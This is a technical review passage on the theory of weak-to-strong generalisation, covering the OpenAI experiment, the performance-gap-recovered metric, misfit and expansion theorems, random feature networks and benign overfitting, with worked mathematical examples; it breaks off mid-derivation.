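# Weak-to-strong generalisation without pre-training: proofs that a student network can outperform its teacher from random initialisation

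## The question and the simple models used to study it

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a machine learning model, the student, learns a task only from labels supplied by another model, the teacher, and becomes more accurate than the teacher. The teacher has trained on true labels, but the student has not. Researchers use true labels to measure the student's performance after training.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) named the effect. The team was worried about how people would supervise future AI systems that outperform them. Human raters guide chatbots by marking replies as good or bad, and this method fails once the raters can no longer tell good replies from bad ones. Nobody could test this directly, so the team used a small language model in place of the human rater and a large one in place of the system being supervised.

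### The OpenAI experiment and its puzzle

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had gone through pre-training, the first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Their pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, from models about as capable as GPT-2 to GPT-4 itself. For each task, the team first trained a small model further on true labels, a step called fine-tuning. This teacher then labelled examples it had not trained on, and the team fine-tuned a large model on those labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned the same large model on true labels to find out how well it could have done, and called this result the ceiling.

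To compare tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's gain in test accuracy over its teacher when trained on the teacher's labels, divided by its gain over the teacher when trained on true labels. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on true labels scores 1. In a side experiment on images, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without labels. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 42%.

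On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the smallest teachers and above 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Results were weakest in reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The models are now long outdated, but later theory tries to explain the same effect.

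A student outperforming its teacher needs explaining because agreeing with the teacher lowers the student's training loss just as much when the teacher is wrong as when it is right. In its announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that a naive observer would expect the student to copy all the teacher's mistakes. Students must have copied some, since they agreed with their teachers on a larger share of the test questions than the teachers got right. Yet larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

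Burns and colleagues proposed pre-training as an explanation for how a student can outperform its teacher. A large model trained on a vast body of text may already represent the concept behind the task. If so, it needs the teacher's labels only to identify that concept, not to learn it from scratch.

If that were the whole explanation, a student without pre-training should gain nothing. Since 2024, theoretical work has tested this by studying whether the student's size, architecture or training rule can produce the effect when the student starts from random or zero weights. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) asked whether being bigger is enough on its own. They set aside the more obvious ways for a student to get ahead, which are searching longer before answering, improving through self-play, and bringing better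 prior knowledge, as a Chinese speaker does when a non-speaker teaches them to pronounce Chinese names.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call pre-training the essential prerequisite for weak-to-strong generalisation in language models. They present a simple model in which a student without pre-training fails to learn the target. The target depends on a single hidden direction in a space of d dimensions, with no linear or quadratic trend along it. A random starting point has an overlap of only order 1/√d with that direction, and training on a number of examples proportional to d does not increase the overlap, even with true labels. Yao and colleagues grant that the effect can arise without pre-training under other assumptions.

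The two sets of results are compatible. In Yao and colleagues' analysis, the student needs pre-training because it has to find its direction on a non-convex loss surface, where gradient descent can stall. In most of the simple models, the trainable weights enter the prediction linearly, so the squared loss is convex and gradient descent from zero cannot get stuck.

### What "no pre-training" can mean

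The phrase covers students of rather different kinds, and a proof about one does not automatically carry over to another.

Medvedev and colleagues draw the student's hidden layer at random, freeze it, and train only the output weights, starting from zero. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) uses the same design. Before training, such a student has not been fitted to any data, so this is the cleanest test of whether size alone can let a student outperform its teacher.

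In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) also train the hidden layer. Their models are convolutional networks, which apply the same filters to every patch of an input. The teacher is linear and the student has two layers with a non-linearity between them, so the student's advantage is its architecture. This setup is closer to how people train real networks, but it requires harder mathematics and more stylised data.

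The remaining theories use abstract linear models. In the basic setting of *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), for instance, teacher and student both fit a linear predictor to Gaussian inputs. The proof does not depend on where the inputs came from, so they could be raw measurements or the output of a pre-trained network. Moniri and Hassani motivate the linear model as a description of fine-tuning, and they read several earlier theories as statements about fixed, pre-trained features. A theorem of this type is therefore evidence for an effect without pre-training only if it does not assume features that suit the student to the task. The evidence is good when both models work with identical inputs and differ only in how they train. But if the student needs better-aligned features than the teacher, something has to supply them, and in practice that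 is usually pre-training.

### Two stages and two errors

Nearly all of this work shares one procedure. There is a target function f, which assigns the true label f(x) to each input x. In the first stage the teacher trains on true labels and becomes a fixed function f_T. In the second stage the student receives fresh inputs with the labels f_T(x), trains on those, and becomes f_S. Both then face the same test, the mean squared error against the target:

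L_T = E[(f_T(x) − f(x))²]  and  L_S = E[(f_S(x) − f(x))²]

Here E is the average over inputs. The usual scaling sets E[f(x)²] = 1, so a predictor that always outputs zero has an error of 1. Weak-to-strong generalisation means L_S < L_T. The student minimises E[(f_S(x) − f_T(x))²], which does not involve the target f.

In terms of these errors the performance gap recovered becomes

PGR = (L_T − L_S) / (L_T − L_ceiling) ≥ (L_T − L_S) / L_T

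where L_ceiling is the error the student would have had after training on true labels. The inequality holds whenever the student improves on its teacher, because L_ceiling cannot be negative. Medvedev and colleagues work with the right-hand side, which spares them from having to calculate the ceiling. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student's 0.05, the PGR is at least 0.75, whatever the ceiling may be.

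PGR distinguishes poorly between students when errors are small. If a teacher has an error of 0.01, a student with an error of 0.001 has a PGR of at least 0.9, and one with an error of 0.0001 has a PGR of at least 0.99. These scores are close, but the second student's error is a tenth of the first's and equals the square of the teacher's. The sharper theorems therefore state L_S as a power of L_T.

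The teacher's errors also have different causes in different models. Medvedev and colleagues give their teacher unlimited true data and let it reach the best fit that its few units allow, so its errors come only from its small size. Moniri and Hassani's teacher sees a limited number of noisy examples and may have fitted some of the noise. A student that can correct one kind of error may not be able to correct the other.

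### Random feature networks

A random feature network is a two-layer network of the form

f_w(x) = Σ_i w_i σ(⟨u_i, x⟩), with the sum running over M hidden units.

Each hidden unit takes the inner product of the input with its own vector u_i and applies a fixed function σ, often the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). The vectors u_i are chosen at random, and training changes only the output weights w_i. Rahimi and Recht introduced this construction in 2007 to save computation in kernel methods, and theorists have since used it as a tractable model of deep networks.

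Oliveira and Paquette chose this setup partly because a model's strength is then unambiguously its width. The teacher has M_T units and the student has M_S, with M_S much larger. Both draw their units from the same distribution, so the student's only advantage is having more features. They also chose it because the errors of both models follow from the eigenvalues of a single kernel.

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs look to the network. For a random feature network it is the average product of a unit's responses to them:

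K(x, x′) = E_u[σ(⟨u, x⟩) σ(⟨u, x′⟩)] = Σ_k ψ_k e_k(x) e_k(x′)

In a narrow network, this average depends on which units were randomly drawn. As the width grows, it approaches K whatever the draw, which is why theorists often take the student to be infinitely wide. Medvedev and colleagues note that their infinite-width results extend to finite students that are wide enough.

The right-hand side of the formula splits the kernel into eigendirections. Each eigendirection e_k is a function of the input, is orthogonal to the others, and has an eigenvalue ψ_k. The eigenvalues are conventionally listed in decreasing order. Any function the network can represent is a weighted sum of the e_k. If the teacher's coefficient on e_k is b_k and the target's is a_k, the teacher's squared error is the sum of (b_k − a_k)² over all k. The error can therefore be measured separately in each direction, and a student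 can improve on the teacher in some directions while copying it in others.

For ReLU units and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the eigendirections are the spherical harmonics, which are polynomials sorted by degree. Oliveira and Paquette show that the eigenvalues at a fixed degree k shrink like d^(−k−1) as the dimension grows. A wide network learns each direction at a speed equal to its eigenvalue, so a quadratic pattern takes roughly d times as long to learn as a linear one. The eigenvalue is zero for odd degrees from three upwards, so a network of this type cannot represent a cubic harmonic at any width.

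### Training rules

The student's training rule matters as much as its size, and three rules recur throughout the theory. The simplest to analyse is gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps:

dw/dt = −∇L(w), with w(0) = 0

Here L is the training loss and t is the training time. An early-stopped student is one whose training ends at some finite t.

Ridge regression replaces the clock with a penalty on large weights. For n training examples with feature vectors x_j and labels y_j, it chooses

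w = argmin (1/n) Σ_j (y_j − ⟨w, x_j⟩)² + λ‖w‖²

where the ridge penalty λ sets the price of a large weight vector. The two rules look unrelated, but Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, worked out how closely they correspond. In an eigendirection with eigenvalue ψ, gradient flow at time t has fitted a share 1 − exp(−ψt) of the training labels, and ridge regression fits a share ψ/(ψ + λ). (For a finite dataset these are eigenvalues of the data's own covariance matrix, which play the part of the kernel eigenvalues.)

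Suppose one direction has eigenvalue 1 and another has eigenvalue 0.01. At t = 10, gradient flow has fitted almost all of the signal in the first direction and about 10% in the second. Ridge regression with λ = 1/t = 0.1 fits 91% and 9%. Both rules fit much more of the signal in strong directions than in weak ones, and the later results on early stopping and regularisation rely on this selectivity in different ways.

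Ali and colleagues also proved that the estimation error of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t, but their proof assumes that the labels have independent random noise of constant variance. A teacher's errors are not noise of this kind, so applying the bound to students would require further argument.

Minimum-norm interpolation is what remains when the restraint disappears. If a model has more weights than training examples, many weight vectors will usually fit every label exactly, and the rule picks the shortest of them:

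w = argmin ‖w‖ subject to ⟨w, x_j⟩ = y_j for every j

For example, with two weights and the single requirement w_1 + w_2 = 2, the minimum-norm solution is (1, 1) rather than (2, 0). Gradient flow from zero converges to this solution as t goes to infinity, and so does ridge regression as λ goes to zero, which is why the method is also called "ridgeless" regression. The student then fits all its training labels exactly, including their errors. Its predictions between the training examples depend on the features.

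### The copying baseline

These definitions are enough to prove a negative result that every positive one has to get around. Suppose that the student can express the teacher's function, that it has unlimited inputs labelled by the teacher, and that it trains to convergence without a penalty. Its training loss E[(f_S(x) − f_T(x))²] then has a minimum of zero, and the minimum requires f_S = f_T on essentially every input. If the loss is convex in the trainable weights, as it is for random features, gradient flow gets there. Substituting f_T for f_S in the definition of L_S gives

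L_S = E[(f_T(x) − f(x))²] = L_T

and the PGR is zero. The number of extra units the student has makes no difference.

Medvedev and colleagues observed this in simulations. They trained students with 16,384 ReLU units on the labels of teachers with between 16 and 256 units, in 32 dimensions. When training was stopped at a well-chosen time, the student's error was far below the teacher's, but with further training it rose until the two were equal. Oliveira and Paquette's formula for the student's error has the same endpoints. It equals 1 at time zero, when the student predicts nothing, and L_T at infinite time, so any gain over the teacher has to occur in between.

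The argument doesn't depend on where the student starts, so it also applies to pre-trained students. Burns and colleagues noted the same about their own language models. With infinite data, naively fitting the teacher's labels should make the student imitate the teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Pre-training can affect which functions a student reaches early in training, or which one it settles on when data are scarce, but it cannot help in this idealised limit. The student can outperform its teacher only if one of the other conditions fails. It may be unable to represent the teacher's errors, or something such as early stopping or a ridge penalty may keep it from fitting them fully. It may also have only finitely many labels, so that it can differ from the teacher on other inputs.

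Early stopping was already regarded as a defence against bad labels. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) replaced half the labels of a set of handwritten digits with random ones, stopped training early, and found that the network still assigned nearly all the training images their true labels. Random errors scatter among similar inputs and average out. The paper's theorem relies on this, requiring that, with labels of −1 and 1, at most a quarter of the labels in any cluster of similar inputs are wrong. A teacher's error, however, is a fixed function of the input, so the teacher can mislabel an entire cluster in the same way every time, and more data from that teacher won't correct the mistake.

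## First theories: teacher errors that the student cannot fit (2024)

In May 2024, two groups published proofs that a student can outperform its teacher. Both rely on the student being unable to reproduce some of the teacher's errors, so the argument that the student would just copy its teacher fails. The theory for regression measures how far the trained student remains from its teacher, while the theory for classification depends on which inputs resemble each other.

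### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe each model as a fixed representation, which turns an input into a list of features, with a simple trainable function on top. In practice this function is often a single linear layer. The student's features determine which functions it can express, and from these it picks the one closest to the teacher. The squared distance that remains is the misfit:

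misfit = E[(f_S(x) − f_T(x))²]

The theorem has three assumptions. The set of functions open to the student is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The target f belongs to the set. And the student finds the member closest to the teacher over the whole input distribution, not just over a sample. Then

L_S ≤ L_T − misfit

The teacher can be any function at all, so its errors may be as systematic as one likes.

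The proof takes a few lines. Writing f_T − f as (f_T − f_S) + (f_S − f) and squaring gives

L_T = misfit + L_S + 2E[(f_T − f_S)(f_S − f)]

It remains to show that the last term is not negative. Take a small step s from the student towards the target, to g = f_S + s(f − f_S). By convexity g is still in the student's set, so it cannot be closer to the teacher than f_S is. Expanding E[(f_T − g)²] ≥ misfit and dividing by s gives

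2E[(f_T − f_S)(f_S − f)] + s·L_S ≥ 0

and letting s shrink to zero completes the proof.

The functions can be treated as points, with the mean squared difference between two functions as their squared distance. The student is the teacher's projection onto the convex set, so the lines from the student to the teacher and to the target meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The side from teacher to target is opposite this angle, so its square is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. If the set is a linear space, such as all linear combinations of some fixed features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

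If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student can express the target, so the ceiling error is zero and the PGR is at least 0.4.

These numbers arise, for example, when the target is x_1, the teacher is 0.755x_1 + 0.2x_2, and x_1 and x_2 are independent with mean zero and variance one. The teacher's error is 0.245² + 0.2², or about 0.10. A student that can use only x_1 learns 0.755x_1. This removes the error from x_2 but keeps the teacher's underestimate of the x_1 coefficient, so the student's error is 0.245², or about 0.06.

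A real student can rarely represent the target exactly and never has unlimited data. Charikar and colleagues' second theorem allows for both. If the best function in the student's set has error ε, and the student trains on n labelled examples, the bound on L_S gains terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4). With ε = 0.01 and a teacher error of 0.10, one term in the proof, 2√(ε·L_T), is 0.063, which would cancel the whole guaranteed gain of 0.04 in the example.

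### How well misfit predicted the gain

In the synthetic experiments, a random five-layer network supplied the true features. The teacher's representation was a two-layer network and the student's was an eight-layer network. Charikar and colleagues pre-trained both on 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each, froze them, and ran the teacher–student procedure on 100 new tasks, training only a linear layer. The student's gain over the teacher matched the misfit almost exactly, as the geometry predicts for a linear class that comes close to containing the target.

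They then trained models to predict properties of molecules, such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pre-trained on molecules for 100 epochs. The teachers had two layers with between 8 and 96 hidden units each, and were pre-trained for two epochs. Gain and misfit rose together, but the simple inequality did not hold. The table compares the student's actual error with the teacher's error minus the misfit, which would be an upper limit on the student's error if the first theorem applied. The errors are unnormalised, so they can be well above 1.

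| Dataset | Teacher's hidden size | Teacher error − misfit | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| Lipop | 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| ESOL | 96 | −0.89 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | −0.16 | 5.00 |
| FreeSolv | 64 | 2.91 | 3.84 |

The student's error was above the supposed limit for every teacher on all three datasets. Some of the limits were negative, which a squared error cannot be, so the second theorem's extra terms must have been substantial. Misfit was still somewhat useful for ranking teachers. Choosing the teacher with the lowest error minus misfit led to the best student on Lipop and ESOL, but on FreeSolv it picked the teacher of size 32 over the better one of size 64.

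In another experiment, Charikar and colleagues cut the synthetic pre-training to 5 tasks with 250 examples each. The eight-layer network then learned worse features than the two-layer one, and as a student it did worse than its teacher. They concluded that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's representation and not only to its expressive power.

### Cross-entropy and other losses

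The first theorem covers squared error, while most of the OpenAI experiments were on classification, where the usual loss is cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the argument to Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence measures how far a convex function ψ lies above its own tangent:

D(p, q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ⟨p − q, ∇ψ(q)⟩

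Squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions are both Bregman divergences. All Bregman divergences obey a version of the Pythagorean inequality, so the projection proof also works for them. KL divergence differs from cross-entropy only by a term that the model's predictions do not affect, so for classification, the student's cross-entropy against the truth is at most the teacher's minus KL(f_S ‖ f_T).

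Ordinary training minimises KL(f_T ‖ f_S), with the teacher's labels as the first argument. The theorem requires the student to minimise the reverse, KL(f_S ‖ f_T), because Bregman divergences are always convex in their first argument but not always in their second.

A further problem was that the student's set of logistic classifiers is not convex, because the average of two logistic classifiers is usually not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers on the same features, which adds an error term of order √(c/k) for c classes. They also need regularisation to keep predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1, and they still assume that the student can express the target.

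Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this recipe with k = 100 on four text classification tasks, using the smallest GPT-2 model as teacher and its three larger versions as students. Every student had a lower test loss than the teacher, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. With AlexNet as teacher and two stronger vision models as students, the student with the larger misfit again had the lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, whereas the theorem predicts a gain at least as large as the misfit, up to the error term. They attribute much of the discrepancy to the assumption about the target, since even students trained on true labels had a noticeable test loss. When they replaced the true labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the best possible student, gain and misfit agreed much better. This supports their explanation, but the gain in that evaluation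 measures progress towards the best student's predictions rather than the true labels.

### Mislabelled inputs with correctly labelled neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, base their analysis on similarity between inputs. The teacher can be a crude rule, such as "a review containing the word *incredible* is positive", and can leave some inputs unlabelled.

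Within one true class, an input is good if the teacher has labelled it correctly and bad if the teacher has labelled it wrongly. The share of bad inputs among those labelled, α, must be below one half. Each input x has a neighbourhood N(x) of similar inputs, for instance its paraphrases. A classifier is robust at x if it gives x and all its neighbours the same label.

The expansion condition requires good inputs to have enough bad neighbours. It holds with constant c if every sufficiently large set U of good inputs satisfies

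P(N(U) | bad) > c · P(U | good)

With c = 0.8, for example, a set containing half of the good inputs must have more than 40% of the bad inputs as neighbours. The condition applies only to sets made up of the good inputs that one of the student's possible classifiers labels correctly and robustly.

Now take a student that is right on most good inputs. If it is also robust there, it must give the correct label to their neighbours, including those the teacher got wrong. It could copy the teacher's mistakes on these neighbours only by getting many good inputs wrong too, and that would raise its training loss. Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the student's true error within the class:

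true error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 3c/2) + (2α/(1 − 2α)) · P(student not robust)

The bound holds if the student disagrees with its teacher, or fails to be robust, on at most a fraction (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the inputs. Without expansion, the best upper bound on the true error is the disagreement plus α. If α = 0.10, c = 0.8, and a fully robust student disagrees with its teacher on 8% of inputs, its true error is at most 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, against the teacher's 0.10. The theorem doesn't cover a student that copies the teacher exactly, because that student would have to switch labels between neighbours on more than a quarter of the inputs.

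Earlier theories of this type required the student to be robust, in the strict sense just defined, on most inputs. Lang and colleagues also prove a version in which the student only has to give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, provided that expansion does not depend on a few rare neighbours. A companion theorem bounds the student's error on inputs that the teacher left unlabelled.

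Their experiment used film reviews from IMDb. The teacher counted the words "incredible" and "horrible", chose the sentiment of the more frequent one, and abstained on ties, so it labelled only 6% of the reviews. Both students were linear classifiers, one on word counts and the other on SentenceBERT, a pre-trained model that represents the meaning of a text.

| | Negative reviews the teacher labelled | Positive reviews the teacher labelled | All reviews |
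|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 89.5% | 67.1% | – |
| Word-count student | 89.5% | 67.1% | 50.1% |
| SentenceBERT student | 95.5% | 69.1% | 81.8% |

The word-count student reproduced its teacher's accuracy exactly and labelled all other reviews negative. It could do better, reaching 84.9% accuracy when trained on true labels, but it could also fit the teacher perfectly by putting all its weight on two words. The SentenceBERT student could not pick out these words as easily, and it corrected more than half of the teacher's errors on negative reviews. On positive reviews, its gain was smaller than the variation between training runs.

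The measured expansion fits this difference. For negative reviews, it was 0.85 and the calculated bound on the student's error was 5%. For positive reviews, it was 0.50 and the bound was 37%, worse than the teacher's own error of 33%. These figures are only indicative, because Lang and colleagues left the robustness term out of the calculation and searched for the worst-expanding set with a heuristic that could have missed it.

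### Why neither theory explains the advantage of size

If the student in the two-variable example also receives x_2 as an input, it can represent the teacher's function, 0.755x_1 + 0.2x_2, exactly. It then copies the teacher, and its error rises from 0.06 back to 0.10. More generally, under squared error, once a linear student can express the target, its gain over the teacher equals the misfit between them, and adding more features can only reduce that misfit.

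Lang and colleagues' theory has the same property. The expansion constant is a worst case over the sets the student's classifiers can generate, and a larger collection of classifiers generates more sets. If the neighbourhoods stay fixed, making the student more expressive can therefore only lower the constant and weaken the guarantee.

Greater size can help a student express the target. But the student can gain only if it can express the target and cannot express the teacher's errors, and greater size makes the second condition harder to meet. In the GPT-2 experiments, misfit grew with size because the larger models had different pre-trained features, rather than the smaller models' features plus more. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which later proved a misfit result without convexity, criticises the earlier theorems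 for not explaining why a larger student is usually needed.

A randomly initialised student can meet most of the formal assumptions of the misfit theorem. If only its output weights are trainable, the functions it can represent form a linear space, which is convex, and gradient flow with unlimited labels finds the function in that space closest to the teacher. A wide enough ReLU student also approximates the targets that Medvedev and colleagues study, which combine linear functions with even polynomials. But the student approximates a narrower teacher of the same type just as well, so its misfit tends to zero and the theorem guarantees only that L_S ≤ L_T.

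Pre-training does not appear in the expansion theorem either. Neighbours could be inputs that lie close together, and a smooth random network might treat them alike. Expansion would still fail wherever the teacher mislabels an entire cluster, because the inputs inside it would have few correctly labelled neighbours. Paraphrases are more useful neighbours because they can connect a review containing "incredible" to one without it, but a student has to recognise them as similar. SentenceBERT had learned to recognise paraphrases before it saw any of the teacher's labels. In all three papers' experiments, every student that outperformed its teacher had features that came from pre-training or were built from the target's own representation.

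The misfit theorem can still guarantee a gain for a student with random features if its convex set contains only the functions whose weight vector has at most a certain length. In a very wide network, representing a coefficient b on an eigendirection with eigenvalue ψ takes a squared weight length of b²/ψ, so the same coefficient takes a hundred times as much squared length at ψ = 0.01 as at ψ = 1. If the target lies in directions with large eigenvalues and many of the teacher's errors lie in directions with small ones, a suitable cap on weight length admits the target and excludes the teacher. The misfit is then positive and the student is guaranteed a gain, although the gain is subject to the quadratic limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved for convex sets containing the zero function. This gain comes from restricting the student's weights, not from its width alone.

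## Benign overfitting: students that fit wrong labels and still predict well (2024 to early 2025)

In both of the first theories, the student does better by not fitting some of its teacher's labels. But large neural networks can often fit any labels, including wrong ones. A student that fits every label can still differ from its teacher on inputs outside the training set.

A model shows benign overfitting if it fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well on new inputs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) traces the name to Bartlett and colleagues in 2020. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts benign overfitting with tempered overfitting, where fitting the label errors makes predictions clearly worse but still roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting, where it ruins them.

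Wu and Sahai (2025) applied the idea to students and teachers in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. In their main result, first released in October 2024, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%. The student fits all of the teacher's labels exactly, but its own accuracy still approaches 100%.

### Wu and Sahai's model

The task is to sort inputs into two classes, where the true label is the sign of one Gaussian variable, x_1. Each model receives a long list of Gaussian features that vary more in a few directions than in the rest. For both models, x_1 lies along one of these high-variance directions, but neither model is given that direction in advance.

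All sizes are powers of n, the number of true labels the teacher trains on:

- The model has d = n^p features, with p > 1, so there are more features than true labels.
- Of the directions, s = n^r are favoured, with r < 1.
- The favoured directions together account for a share n^(−q) of the total variance, so a larger q means less favouring.
- The student trains on m = n^u of the teacher's labels, with u > 1.

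Each favoured direction then has variance λ_F ≈ n^(p−q−r), and each unfavoured one has variance about 1. The model requires q < p − r, so that λ_F grows with n.

The teacher and the student have different exponents. The table gives an example for n = 100, adapted from one of Wu and Sahai's diagrams.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents (p, q, r) | (1.4, 0.9, 0.4) | (2.5, 0.9, 0.8) |
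| Features | about 630 | 100,000 |
| Favoured directions | about 6 | about 40 |
| Variance of each favoured direction | about 1.6 | about 40 |

The student's favoured directions include all of the teacher's favoured directions, and its unfavoured directions include all of the teacher's unfavoured ones. The student can therefore represent the teacher's function exactly, so the misfit theorem does not guarantee a gain.

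Both models use minimum-norm interpolation. The teacher fits its n true labels, then labels m new inputs +1 or −1, and the student fits those labels. Wu and Sahai measure error as the share of unseen inputs a model misclassifies, rather than as mean squared error.

### How the true signal survives

A linear model classifies an input by the sign of a score. Wu and Sahai split this score into two parts:

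score = SU · x_1 + CN · g

Here x_1 has variance one, and g is a standard Gaussian variable independent of x_1. They call SU the survival of the true signal and CN its contamination. The model's accuracy depends only on their ratio:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(SU/CN)

A ratio of 1 gives an accuracy of 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%.

The size of each part follows from the geometry of high dimensions. With far more features than examples, any two training inputs are almost orthogonal, and each has a squared length of about d. The minimum-norm solution is then roughly the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, divided by d. After training on k true labels, and leaving out constant factors, the model has

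- a survival of λ_F · k/d,
- a contamination of λ_F · √(ks)/d from the other favoured directions,
- a contamination of √(k/d) from the unfavoured directions.

Every example pushes the weight on x_1 the same way, so the survival grows in proportion to k. In the other directions the pushes have random signs and largely cancel, so the contamination grows only like √k. The model can still fit every label exactly, because each training input has its own pattern across the unfavoured directions that the model can use to fit its label. A new input has a different pattern, which barely overlaps with those of the training inputs. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes benign overfitting in similar terms, as noise trapped in directions that are invisible at test time.

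Dividing survival by contamination gives √(k/s) for the favoured directions and λ_F · √(k/d) for the unfavoured ones. For k = n these ratios are n^((1−r)/2) and n^(τ/2), where

τ = p + 1 − 2(q + r)

As n grows, accuracy approaches 100% if τ is positive and falls to chance if τ is negative. The exponent 1 − r is always positive here. The teacher in the table has τ = 2.4 − 2.6 = −0.2, so its accuracy slowly approaches 50%. The estimates above give about 68% at n = 100 and 58% at n = 1,000,000.

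The student's labels contain systematic errors as well as random noise, because the teacher puts weight on the same wrong directions for every input. The student learns these errors along with the signal, but it scales each direction by that direction's variance in its own features. The true direction has a variance of about 40, while most of the teacher's misplaced weight lies in unfavoured directions with a variance of about 1. The signal therefore becomes about 40 times stronger relative to those errors. The student also has random contamination of its own, which shrinks relative to the signal as the number of labels grows.

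### The boundary between guessing and near-perfect prediction

Wu and Sahai's theorem gives the number of labels the student needs. In what follows, p_T, q_T and r_T are the teacher's exponents, and p, q, r and τ belong to the student. The theorem assumes that q + r > u, that q_T + r_T > 1, and that u < (p + 1 + q + r − q_T − r_T)/2. As n grows, the student's error tends to

- 0 if u > q_T + r_T − min{1 − r, τ},
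- 1/2 if u < q_T + r_T − min{1 − r, τ}.

The teacher's own error tends to 1/2 if p_T + 1 − 2(q_T + r_T) is negative.

In the example, 1 − r = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, so the boundary is at u = 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. The assumptions also require u < 1.7. For n = 100, ignoring constant factors, the student succeeds with about 250 to 2,500 labels. With fewer labels, the random contamination outweighs the signal. When the labels far outnumber the student's features, Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher, as in the copying baseline.

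The half of the theorem that predicts failure looks too pessimistic, because the boundary ignores p_T, which affects the teacher's accuracy. If p_T rises from 1.4 to 2 in the example, the teacher becomes almost perfect, yet the formula still predicts that a student with u = 1.1 will do no better than chance. The same student would succeed with only n true labels, so it is hard to see why it should fail with more labels that are nearly all true. This objection does not apply to the half that predicts success.

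Wu and Sahai's result, in which a near-random teacher trains a near-perfect student, is also compatible with a theorem by Medvedev and colleagues. That theorem shows, for a broad class of models, that a student's squared error can approach zero only if its teacher's does, but a student can classify well even when its squared error is large. For example, a student that outputs 0.01·x_1 always has the right sign, but its squared error against x_1 is 0.98, hardly better than always predicting zero. Similarly, in the regime Wu and Sahai's theorem covers, their student's scores shrink towards zero as n grows, and only the signs become reliable.

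Wu and Sahai also ran simulations with n = 50, using one student with 2,500 features, for which the theorem predicts success, and one with about 350, for which it predicts failure. The teacher's accuracy was close to random guessing, and the student's accuracy rose with the number of labels, but without a sharp jump. They point out that the theorem describes a limit, and a small experiment may be far from it. They also expect real tasks to show a milder transition, between two intermediate error levels, because the true direction rarely lines up exactly with one of the directions of the covariance.

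The theorem extends to tasks where an input can have several labels. Wu and Sahai argue that several labels can help even when each input has only one true class. With many classes, a true label marks one class as correct and all others as wrong, so each class has few positive examples. A teacher that gives a separate yes or no for every class supplies more positive examples, although they are noisier. In some regimes, a student trained on these labels would succeed, while one trained on the same number of true single-class labels would fail.

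### A worked example with squared error

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives a simpler example in which both models predict a number. The error is the mean squared error on new inputs, so it corresponds to L_T and L_S.

The target y is a standard Gaussian variable. The student receives y itself as one of its features, while the teacher receives a blurred version:

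z = √η · y + √(1 − η) · ζ

Here ζ is Gaussian noise independent of y, and η is the signal strength, between 0 and 1. Each model also receives a very large number of pure noise features, so it can fit any set of training labels.

With enough true labels, the teacher finds the best way to predict y from z. Both have variance one and their correlation is √η, so the best prediction is √η · z:

f_T = η · y + √(η(1 − η)) · ζ

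Its error has two independent parts. The teacher underestimates the coefficient on y by 1 − η, and it adds some of the noise ζ. Therefore

L_T = (1 − η)² + η(1 − η) = 1 − η

The student now fits f_T. Its informative feature is y, which can account for η · y but not for the noise, because ζ is independent of y. On new inputs the student therefore predicts approximately η · y, and

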